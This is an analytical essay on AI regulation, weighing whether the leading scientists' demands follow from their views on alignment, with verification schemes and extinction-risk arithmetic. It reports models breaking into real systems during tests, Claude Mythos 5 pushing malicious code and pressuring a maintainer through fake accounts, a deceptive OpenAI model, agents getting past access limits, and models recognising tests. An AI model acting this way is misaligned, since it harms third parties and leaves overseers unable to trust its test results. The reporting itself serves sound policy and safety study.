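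The International Atomic Energy Agency is a limited precedent for an AI agency because it mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which of their civilian sites to open. An AI agency would need access to those two countries first, and either could veto any action by the Security Council. A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles and let each other's inspectors visit their bases. More than three years after Bengio's testimony, no AI treaty of this kind exists.

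Scientists from the two countries have found it easier to agree. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior researchers from China and the West, and Bengio, Russell and Andrew Yao helped convene the first one in England in October 2023. The participants asked governments to require registration of models above certain capability levels. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed five red lines in a statement that Hinton also signed. They said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers about its ability to do any of these things. In Venice that September, they called for international agreements on emergency preparedness and funding for verification research. Another statement followed in Shanghai in July 2025.

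Governments have adopted only parts of this, and none of the agreements described here limits what a company may build. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, at a summit that produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen they agreed that a human should be involved in any major military action. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. The channel resembles the emergency planning that the scientists requested in Venice, but the governments haven't said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due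 in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" international red lines by the end of 2026, with ways to enforce them. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell. It gave examples, such as AI that controls nuclear weapons or copies itself, but left the final list to governments. Two days after it was published, a White House adviser told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. With less than a month left before the deadline, governments have not reached such an agreement.

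### Checking chips and data centres

An agreement would be easier to reach if each side could check what the other was doing. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. A government that cares only about national survival would go ahead, because restraint looks more dangerous. If inspections cut the chance of China building one to 5%, restraint would be safer.

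Inspectors would start with hardware. They could compare sales records with the chips they find, and look for large data centres by satellite or electricity use. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe several options. Chips could report securely on the code they run, which some can already do to a limited extent. Power meters could help distinguish training from other work. The two sides could also let an AI system they both trust examine their confidential data and report only whether each is complying.

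Inspectors could also rerun small samples of the work that a data centre claims to have done. If an operator falsified 1% of its records and inspectors reran 300 at random, the chance of missing every false one would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 5\%$$

Spot checks can be quite effective, provided the records cover all the chips and inspectors can reproduce each calculation closely enough to recognise a false one. The checks wouldn't reveal a data centre that its operator never declared.

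None of this technology is mature, and Fist and colleagues estimate that barely 50 people in the world work on it. Developers might also escape notice by spreading a training run over many small sites. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules partly because Chinese companies could rent computing power in other countries.

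Secrecy is a further obstacle, because an inspection that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal military or commercial secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be manageable, because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. Such a clear separation already looks doubtful, since the companies most likely to build superintelligence also sell AI to the public and use their products in their own research. Inspectors could realistically count large data centres today, but not prove that nobody is using one for forbidden research.

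### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI research. A copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatories from that day, 267 of them anonymous. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported a higher total the next day. Amodei signed, and OpenAI issued a statement of support.

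The signatories know the commercial pressure firsthand, so their testimony deserves some weight. But "we can't slow down alone" is also a convenient belief for a company. OpenAI paused its own model training after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company can therefore stop briefly without waiting for its rivals, but the statement contains no evidence on whether one could stop for six months.

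Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI might also want a slowdown because they are spending so much money. That is a reason to be suspicious of chief executives, but it doesn't refute the claim about competition. A company that wanted to save money would prefer a slowdown that also bound its competitors, because slowing alone would let them get ahead.

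The statement's wording also made it easy to sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories asked for the ability to slow down rather than a pause, and that they disagree among themselves. The statement is therefore much better evidence that AI workers want this option than that they want to use it.

Fist and colleagues, who assessed the request, aren't certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the drawbacks. If pacing became necessary, they would have companies that crossed preset danger thresholds move staff and computing power to safer work. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China so that there is more time to manage the risks. This reverses Johnson's argument, since a country that will never slow down gets no safety benefit from being ahead.

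In September 2026 the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI asked the labs to pace development together. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The sponsors had just written binding rules themselves, though their laws mostly require disclosure. Antitrust law could hinder an agreement between the labs, but they wouldn't need one if Congress ordered the same slowdown.

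## Do the demands follow from their beliefs about alignment?

Competition may explain why companies don't slow down on their own, but it justifies slowing them down by law only if what they are building is dangerous. Hinton, Bengio and Russell think it is, largely because of the alignment problem. Most of their argument appears in the statements Bengio and Russell gave the Senate in 2023.

1. No known method reliably gives an advanced AI system the goals its developers intend.
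2. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which systems will be dangerous.
3. Some failures would be impossible to undo.
4. Competition punishes a developer that is cautious on its own.
5. Therefore developers should have to show that a system is safe before they build or release it.

Only the first premise is directly about alignment. The second is about measurement, although researchers who understood how to align a system would probably also be better at recognising a misaligned one. The third, that failures could be irreversible, depends on how capable AI becomes and how well society can defend itself. The fourth is about markets and governments, and could be true even if alignment were easy.

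Removing any one of the premises would weaken the case for the scientists' demands. If regulators could spot dangerous systems, they could ban those and leave the rest alone. If every failure could be undone, liability and product recalls might be enough, as they are for most consumer goods. If caution cost companies nothing, their own safety policies might be enough.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model is dangerous. Its tests catch 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous is

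$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.4}{0.05 \times 0.4 + 0.95 \times 0.9} \approx 2.3\%$$

Passing the test has only about halved the risk. If a failure would cost ten times what the model is worth, the expected loss is 23% of the model's value, so releasing it makes sense. If a failure would cost 1,000 times as much as the model is worth because nobody could stop it, the expected loss is 23 times the model's value. The test result is the same in both cases, so the argument for refusing permission depends heavily on the claim about irreversible failures.

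The argument also has a gap. If nobody can tell which systems are dangerous, developers will struggle to show that theirs are safe, and legislators will struggle to decide which systems need that proof. Bengio accepted in December 2023 that people often don't know an advanced system's properties before building it, which is why he wanted regulators to use proxies such as computation. Any proxy will catch some harmless systems, so the argument needs a further premise, that the rules are worth having even if they stop those systems.

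The premise about competition has mixed support. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell said that the heads of the main AI companies understand the danger but that investors would replace any who disarmed alone, according to Leaders MENA's *Expert Warns AI Arms Race Threatens Humanity*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a criticism that Anthropic's current safety policy drops its earlier promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. But The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that in autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model, planned for release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. So a leading company can give up a product for safety reasons, at least when its own tests clearly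 show a problem.

### Russell: proof before access to the market

Russell's main concern is that nobody can tell what goals a language model has. The model learns to imitate human writing, and people write to persuade, sell or attract a partner. In his July 2023 testimony, Russell argued that the model probably acquires similar goals. His example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and spent pages telling a journalist to leave his wife.

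Russell also doubts that good test results prove much. His research group found that an average player could beat Go programs rated far above the best human, by playing in an unusual style that wouldn't trouble a human opponent. Someone who had tested those programs only against normal play would have thought them unbeatable. This is a strong argument against relying on passed tests, and it explains why Russell asks for proof.

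Russell went further in an October 2026 interview with The Information. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), he said he regrets the term "value alignment", which he first used in 2014, because it made people think that the only solution was a machine that knows exactly what they want. He considers that unattainable. He also rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run.

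That may sound like a case for a permanent ban, but Russell has long proposed a different kind of machine, one that is uncertain about what people want. In 2017 he and three colleagues analysed a simple version. A machine is considering an action whose value to people is $U$, which it doesn't know exactly. It can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. If the person judges correctly, asking is at least as good as either alternative:

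$$E[\max(U, 0)] \geq \max(E[U],\ 0)$$

Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting without asking is worth 2 on average. Asking first is worth 6, because the person will stop the action if it would do harm. The machine therefore has a reason to let people keep control of its off switch. It would not have this reason if it were certain about $U$, because it would then gain nothing by asking.

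The result depends on people judging well, and nobody has shown how to build this kind of uncertainty into a frontier language model. But the result helps make sense of Russell's demand. He told senators in 2023 that he saw no obvious way to fix the problems of imitation except to give up on language models, in their present form, as a good route to general-purpose AI. A law that required proof would keep companies using that route off the market and reward anyone who found a better one. So the demand follows from his view of current designs and doesn't require him to think that safe AI is impossible.

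Russell applied the same reasoning to the calls for a slowdown in September 2026. Amodei had compared pacing to a safety car, which makes racing drivers slow down without stopping the race. Russell objected in the Guardian, as InternetUA reported, that a new aircraft enters service when it has passed its tests, even if they take more than a year. In his view, the length of a slowdown should likewise depend on when safety has been shown, rather than being fixed in advance in the hope that safety research catches up.

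### Bengio: systems with goals of their own

Bengio worries most about systems that pursue goals autonomously. In December 2023 he described three ways such a system could end up with harmful goals. The simplest, which requires no technical failure, is that someone could deliberately tell a powerful system to make its own survival its main goal. Bengio noted that some AI researchers openly want machines to replace humanity, and he thought acting on this should be a crime. Another way is that the developer's safety constraints could fail. Researchers had found a sequence of characters that made ChatGPT answer any question, including how to build weapons.

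The third route starts from how developers train AI. Nobody can write down human moral judgements formally, so developers reward good behaviour and penalise bad behaviour. A system trained like this might come to pursue the reward itself. A capable enough system could then get more reward by taking control from its operators than by doing its job, and it would have to keep control to stop them taking the reward away. Bengio cited theoretical results suggesting this could happen.

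All three routes need a system that acts on goals. Bengio prefers an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals, and LawZero is developing one. Such an AI could also supervise agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm, and the software would block the action if that chance was too high.

This wouldn't remove the need for rules. A company could ask a good predictor which action would most probably achieve a goal, take that action, and repeat the process until it had in effect built an agent. Companies also have a commercial reason to build agents, since customers pay for them. It is therefore reasonable to conclude from Bengio's view that the law should restrict agents while researchers develop something safer. This fits his requests for curbs on AI that develops its own goals or improves itself.

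Bengio's demands didn't soften when he became much more optimistic about alignment in January 2026. This is consistent, because a promising design doesn't make the agents that companies already run any safer. But if he is right about his alternative design, legislators have less reason to stop AI development altogether and more reason to push companies towards that design.

### Hinton: making AI care

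Hinton doubts that people can keep control of something much more intelligent than they are. In August 2025 he suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts, since a mother and her baby are the one familiar case of a less intelligent being influencing a more intelligent one. In his September 2026 interview he said that current systems mainly care about achieving the goal they are given. If safety depends on what training makes a system care about, guiding the training is more useful than adding an off switch. Hinton told the BBC in December 2024 that only government regulation could force large companies to do more safety research.

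Russell and Hinton disagree about who should have the final say. Russell's machine would let a person switch it off. Hinton's would care for people as a mother does, and might overrule them for their own good, as parents often do. People might have no complaint if it cared about the right things, but if developers got this slightly wrong, nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. Testers would also have to distinguish a system that cares from one that has learned to sound caring.

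So Hinton is the most relaxed about AI that people can still control, and he has perhaps the strongest reason to stop before they build AI that they can't. This helps explain why he supports both steering and a prohibition. It also means his position depends more than Russell's on the claim about irreversible failures.

The three men have signed many of the same letters, but they would probably disagree about what a regulator should count as evidence of safety. Russell would look for a guarantee from the system's design. Bengio might accept evidence that a system has no goals of its own, or that a trustworthy predictor can block its actions. Hinton would need to know what goals the system had acquired in training. Legislators who adopt the scientists' shared demand would still have to choose among these standards, or let the regulator choose.

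### Does alignment work on current models?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is close to the kind of safety case the scientists have asked for. It assesses Claude Mythos 5 and another model, and argues that severe, pervasive misalignment in them is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog rud.is, points out that the company nevertheless raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

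Anthropic supports the claim about hidden misalignment with four weaker ones. It considers such misalignment unlikely given its experience with earlier models, and unlikely given its tests of the current ones. It considers it "somewhat unlikely" given its experiments with deliberately bad training, and given the way it trained these particular models. How much the four add up to depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose the odds of hidden misalignment start at one to one, and each piece of evidence divides them by three. If the pieces are independent, the odds fall to

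$$\frac{1}{3^4} = \frac{1}{81}$$

which is a probability of about 1.2%. But if a model that was good at hiding its goals would have produced all four results anyway, they count as little more than one piece of evidence, and the probability is closer to 25%. Anthropic lists this sort of problem among its limitations, including the possibility that models notice tests more often than the company believes. It also considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if severe hidden misalignment is present.

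In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

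The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. If the possibility of a veto affected them, it probably made them kinder, so their criticism deserves at least as much weight as their reassurance.

The reason for the low rating matters more to the scientists' argument than the rating itself. If a company's models are safe because they are aligned, it can build more capable ones with some confidence. But if they are safe because they aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that protection weakens with every new model. It may already be weakening. In its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had much better access and again agreed that the catastrophic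 risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

METR's finding shows only that nobody can yet rule out that Anthropic's models are misaligned, which supports the premise about detecting danger more directly than the one about alignment. METR (2026) had identified one cause in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that the alignment tests might be less sensitive than they looked because the model could recognise them as tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks that companies report. She thinks there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI might try to undermine human control, and worries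 that people are discussing how to audit safety claims before anyone knows how to make claims an auditor could check.

Better evidence of misalignment comes from incidents, though some of them are ambiguous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The instructions described the test as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. A model that attacks what it takes to be a practice target is doing roughly what the testers asked for. Anthropic first wrote to Congress that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later walked the letter back, according to Mowshowitz.

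A separate test gives some reason to doubt that explanation. In July 2026, at the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often, although the same model, when asked separately, often said that such an attack would be harmful. A system that can state the right values and then act against them has the problem that worries Hinton. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much they had improved.

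The incidents also show how long a company can take to notice. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a January break-in, one of the four. The company found it in August while collecting records for METR, and then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding anything else as serious. In most of those transcripts the model had no internet access and so no opportunity to attack anyone, which means that dividing four break-ins by 481 million would understate the failure rate.

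OpenAI's developers presumably wanted the model they scrapped to be honest, but it was deceptive, which supports the premise about alignment. However, they discovered this in testing before release, so at least some misaligned systems can be detected in advance.

The premise about alignment therefore looks well supported for today's methods, and the one about detection looks right in a weaker form, since tests find some problems and miss others. There is less direct evidence that failures will be irreversible. People stopped the systems in all the incidents described here, though METR's reviews suggest that this was largely because the systems weren't capable enough to prevent it. The premise about irreversibility will always depend more on argument, because nobody can observe an irreversible failure and then learn from it.

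### If alignment proved easy

Many of the scientists' demands would still make sense if researchers found a cheap way to give any system exactly the goals its developer wanted and a reliable way to check that it had worked. A perfectly aligned system would do what its owner wanted even if the owner were a terrorist.

| Measure | Premises it relies on most | If alignment proved easy |
|---|---|---|
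| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Danger is hard to detect; competition | Still justified, because companies could still hide accidents and misuse |
| Liability and compulsory insurance | Competition | Still justified, and courts could judge carelessness more easily |
| Testing by outsiders | Danger is hard to detect | Still justified for help with weapons and hacking |
| Limits on publishing the most capable models | Failures are irreversible | Still justified, because anyone could give a copy new goals |
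| Approval before release | Danger is hard to detect; failures are irreversible | Partly, as a check against misuse |
| A regulator's off-switch | Alignment is unsolved; competition | Partly, against an owner who abuses an obedient system |
| Certification of self-improving AI | Alignment is unsolved; failures are irreversible | Partly, because one company could gain an enormous lead |
| Approval before full training | Alignment is unsolved; failures are irreversible | Weakly, mainly to prevent theft or secret use |
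| Compulsory spending on alignment research | Alignment is unsolved; competition | No, though research on misuse would still be worthwhile |
| Prohibition on superintelligence | All four | Hardly, except to prevent a concentration of power |

The risk of misuse supports most of the demands in the upper half of the table. A model that can design a dangerous virus needs controls whether or not it has goals of its own, and Bengio pointed out that such a model could be dangerous even if it struggled with every other task. Misuse is a weaker argument for requiring approval before training, since criminals can't misuse a model that is held securely on its developer's servers.

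Easy alignment could worsen the problem of concentrated power. Someone planning a coup today couldn't be sure that an AI system would obey, and a reliable method of alignment would remove that doubt. In December 2023, Bengio called concentrated power a separate challenge, writing that AI could be dangerous in the hands of people seeking domination "even if we knew how to control AI". His remedies included democratic oversight and several publicly funded laboratories. A ban on superintelligence would also prevent anyone from using it to dominate others, but if the technology were otherwise safe, the ban would sacrifice very large benefits.

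The prohibition statement of October 2025 calls for a scientific consensus on safety and control and for strong public support. If alignment were easy, the first condition would be nearly met, but people might still reasonably object to a safe superintelligence that belonged to one company. There is therefore a stronger case for keeping the second condition after a technical breakthrough, although the scientists have written much less about it.

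Bengio also described a danger that none of these measures addresses well. Companies may hand decisions to AI one by one because it is faster and cheaper than people, and because their competitors are doing the same. People could end up with little practical control even if each system did exactly what its owner asked. An approval system that examines one model at a time would probably miss this.

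### "Unsolved" and "very hard"

The claim that alignment is unsolved (nobody has a method that works today) justifies different laws from the claim that it is very hard (nobody is likely to find one for decades). The scientists' opponents sometimes treat the two claims as the same, and so do some supporters of a ban.

If alignment is merely unsolved, and a system powerful enough to cause an irreversible failure might be close, there is a case for stopping until someone has a method. The length of the halt then depends on how hard the problem turns out to be. If the chance of solving it is $h$ in each year, the chance of still waiting after $t$ years is

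$$(1 - h)^t$$

If the halt has a 20% chance of ending each year, it has about an 11% chance of lasting more than ten years. If the yearly chance is 2%, the chance of it lasting that long rises to about 82%.

A long halt is also much harder to enforce, because a cap on training computation weakens as algorithms improve. If they improve at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, developers could do nine times as much under the same cap after two years and about 59,000 times as much after ten. A government that expects a short halt can therefore concentrate on large data centres, but a long halt requires restricting research as well.

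People can support a conditional halt without agreeing on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, developers will meet the condition soon and lose little time, and if it is hard, the law will keep them from building something that nobody can control. But this works only if someone can tell when alignment has been solved. With tests as weak as the ones METR reviewed, a halt could continue for years after the problem was solved, or end because a method looked better than it was. Measuring alignment is therefore at least as urgent as achieving it, and even people who oppose a halt have reason to fund research on how to measure it.

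None of the three scientists has defended the stronger claim that would justify a permanent ban. Russell's remark in October was about perfect alignment, and he has proposed a way to do without it. Bengio is more hopeful than he was, and Hinton thinks making AI care about people is worth trying. Their beliefs support the conditional wording of the 2025 statement much better than the permanent ban in Sanders and Casar's bill. People who do think the problem is very hard, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, have a better reason to accept a halt lasting decades.

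The argument for even a conditional halt depends on an assumption about timing. Alignment was also unsolved in 1990, but nobody had to stop work, because no system could do much damage. In July 2023 Russell thought that making language models larger was unlikely to produce human-level AI without several conceptual breakthroughs. He wanted to act anyway, and gave the example of Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who dismissed getting power from atoms in a speech in September 1933. Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

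The story is a good reason to distrust confident predictions, but it is a better argument for preparing than for stopping. A legislature worried about surprises could pass a law now whose strictest duties begin when AI reaches certain abilities, as all three scientists proposed in Science. The case for stopping at once is stronger in late 2026 than in 2023, mostly because AI has become far more capable and not because alignment looks harder.

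### People who break the pattern

Views on regulation don't simply follow from views on alignment. Several prominent people don't match the expected pattern, in which optimists about alignment oppose strict rules and pessimists support them.

Amodei is the clearest case among supporters. He thinks that careful companies can build powerful AI safely, and his company's business depends on it. Yet in September 2026 he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the growth of AI's abilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up, and warned that commercial incentives could make the risks worse. He has also said that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed. His position needs only the premises about competition and detecting danger in time, plus the belief that alignment takes work.

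Amodei also fits the pattern better than he seems to. Under his proposed federal law, the government could block a model it found too dangerous, whereas Bengio and Russell want the developer to prove that the model is safe. One would expect about that difference between someone who thinks current methods mostly work and people who think they don't. One would also expect it if commercial interest explained his position, so his case doesn't show which explanation is right.

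Among the opponents, Ng grants that nobody can stop people from removing an open model's safeguards, and LeCun has argued for years that language models can't be made reliably controllable. When Hinton proposed maternal instincts for AI, LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own idea, which is to build machines that can only pursue the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails. Hinton and LeCun therefore agree that today's training methods aren't good enough and that developers need to build the solution into the system. They disagree about the law because LeCun doesn't think language models will ever be capable enough for their unreliability to be catastrophic.

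Narayanan and Kapoor reject a different step in the argument. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue against treating it as a separate species that is autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They think people can control AI without perfect alignment by limiting its access, monitoring it and auditing it, much as companies do with employees they don't fully trust. They would also rather make society more resilient than restrict who may build AI. The attack on Hugging Face counts against this view, since it began when agents got past the kind of limit they recommend, but it doesn't refute the view, because OpenAI could still shut the agents down.

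These opponents could read every METR review, accept that alignment is unsolved, and still vote against licensing. To change their minds, the scientists would have to show that an unaligned system could soon do something people can't reverse. More evidence that models lie or cheat would help only if the models were also getting harder to stop.

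## Do the demands match the extinction risk they state?

Some of the scientists have estimated the probability of an irreversible catastrophe. Most of the bills they have supported look far too weak if those estimates are right, though the estimates seem a poor reason to prohibit a technology if they are only guesses.

### The stated probabilities

The most widely quoted estimate is Hinton's 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, which has been cited on the Senate floor, according to The News International. But he has used roughly the same figure for several different events. In late 2024 he gave it as the chance of extinction within 30 years, according to Madhyamam's *AI could pose an existential threat*. A few months later, TechSpot reported it as his estimate of the chance that AI takes control from people, which they might survive. In July 2025 he spoke of a 20% chance of catastrophic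 harm within 20 years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). In Rogelberg (2026), *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, it is the chance of extinction once superintelligence has been developed. Since the figure hardly changes when the event and the period do, Hinton is probably using it to say that the risk is serious, not reporting the result of a calculation.

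Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher leaving Anthropic, who put the risk above 10% within ten years. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), reported that Hinton also said nobody knows how to make a proper estimate, though 1% would be silly. It is hard to see how he can rule out 1% if nobody can estimate the risk. He used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years and now thinks it could come in ten or less. In October he told the Guardian that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific (Constantin, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, 2026).

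Scher and colleagues quote Bengio's best-known estimate, from 2023, of a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". That estimate may be out of date, since he became much more optimistic about alignment in January 2026. He has also argued that the exact number matters little, telling the Wall Street Journal in October 2025 that even a 1% chance of such a catastrophe would be unacceptable.

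Russell has generally avoided giving his own estimate, because the outcome depends on what people decide to do. He prefers to quote the heads of AI companies. Amodei, for example, has given a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", according to Scher and colleagues. LeCun has called extinction by AI less likely than extinction by an asteroid.

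| Scientist | Latest statement on the size of the risk | Date | Time span | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate" | September 2026 | About ten years | Semafor; 凤凰网 for the time span |
| Bengio | "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic" | 2023 | None given | Scher and colleagues |
| Russell | No figure of his own | | | |
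| LeCun | "zero concerns" about human extinction | October 2026 | None given | Forlini's interview |

Many other researchers share Hinton and Bengio's concern. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who long expected AI to develop fairly gradually, warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor.

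### Risk per year

Safety regulators usually work with yearly or hourly rates. If the risk $r$ is the same every year, a 10% chance over 30 years means

$$1 - (1 - r)^{30} = 0.10, \quad \text{so} \quad r \approx 0.35\%$$

or about one in 285 each year. A 10% chance over ten years comes to about 1.05% a year. Hinton's latest figure is at the bottom of his old range, but because the period is so much shorter, the yearly risk has tripled. (A constant rate is a simplification, since the risk presumably depends on how capable AI is at the time.)

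The American benchmark for damage to a reactor core is less than one in 10,000 per reactor per year, so 0.35% is 35 times as high. The airliner limit of one in a billion flight hours applies to each possible catastrophic failure, which comes to about one in 10 million hours for all of them together. The world's airliners fly very roughly 80 million hours a year, so a fleet that only just met the standard would have about eight crashes a year from these failures. About 440 reactors that only just met their benchmark would together have one damaged core every 23 years on average. Regulators can tolerate rates like these because each accident harms a limited number of people and engineers learn from it. Extinction would happen to all of humanity at once, so a limit on it has to cover the total risk rather than the risk from each system.

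A fairer comparison uses one person's yearly chance of dying. The American safety goal for people living near a reactor works out at about one in 2 million a year. Extinction would kill everyone, so a 0.35% yearly risk of extinction exposes each person to a 0.35% yearly risk of death, about 7,000 times the goal.

Russell has suggested a stricter limit in interviews, saying that a regulator might accept something like a one in 100 million chance of extinction a year. Hinton's older figure implies an annual risk about 350,000 times higher. With 8 billion people alive, Russell's limit corresponds to an average of 80 deaths a year, whereas road accidents kill more than a million. The limit is therefore extremely strict if extinction is only as bad as 8 billion separate deaths, but easier to defend if extinction is much worse because no one would be born afterwards.

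Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year is roughly the chance that an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs will hit the Earth in a given year. If LeCun is right about the odds of extinction, AI may already meet the limit. But no developer could show this by testing, so in practice the limit would require some kind of guarantee from the design.

Scher and colleagues argue that accepting even a 10% chance of extinction is "wholly inconsistent" with how governments manage other risks. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This is a strong argument for precautions but a weaker one for going without the technology, because a country that rejects a reactor can get its electricity another way, and there may be no other way to get some of what superintelligence could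 provide.

### What a year of delay is worth

Suppose a government can delay an advanced AI system by a year. Let $b$ be the value of the benefits people lose by waiting, $L$ the loss if the catastrophe happens, and $d$ the amount by which a year of safety work lowers its probability. Waiting is worthwhile if

$$d \times L > b$$

and the break-even point is $d = b/L$.

American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). At that value, $L$ for 340 million Americans is $3,400 trillion, or about 113 years of the country's output. The table gives the break-even point for three guesses about how much the AI would benefit the United States.

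| What people would gain each year | Value of one year's gain | Break-even fall in risk | As a share of a 10% risk | As a share of a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more output | $3 trillion | 0.09 percentage points | 0.9% | 9% |
| Half as many deaths (1.5 million fewer) | $15 trillion | 0.44 points | 4.4% | 44% |
| Twice the output | $30 trillion | 0.88 points | 8.8% | 88% |

With a starting risk of 10% and research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting is worthwhile for about two years if AI would double output, about eight if it would halve the number of deaths, and more than 20 if it would add only 10% to output. With a starting risk of 1%, waiting is worthwhile only if AI would add just 10% to output, and then only for about two years.

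Under this model, it can be worth building something that is still very dangerous. In the case where output doubles, the government would stop waiting while the risk was still about 8%. The prohibition the three scientists signed would continue until there is broad agreement that superintelligence will be safe. To justify that, one has to expect smaller benefits or faster progress on safety, or count more than the lives of people living now. If counting future generations makes extinction ten times as bad, the break-even points fall to a tenth of those in the table.

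The least certain number is $d$. A year's delay makes AI safer only if researchers use the time well and nobody else builds the system in the meantime. If the delay lets a more reckless developer take the lead, $d$ is negative and waiting makes things worse, whatever the size of the original risk.

### Jones on growth and risk

The table treats each extra dollar as equally valuable, but a second car matters less to most people than the first. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, allowed for this in an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*. In his simplest model, AI makes everyone richer for as long as people use it but carries a constant risk of killing them all, and society has to decide when to stop. It should continue as long as

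$$g > \delta \times v$$

where $g$ is the yearly growth from AI, $\delta$ is the yearly risk of extinction, and $v$ is the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in a year. Jones takes $v$ to be about 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less.

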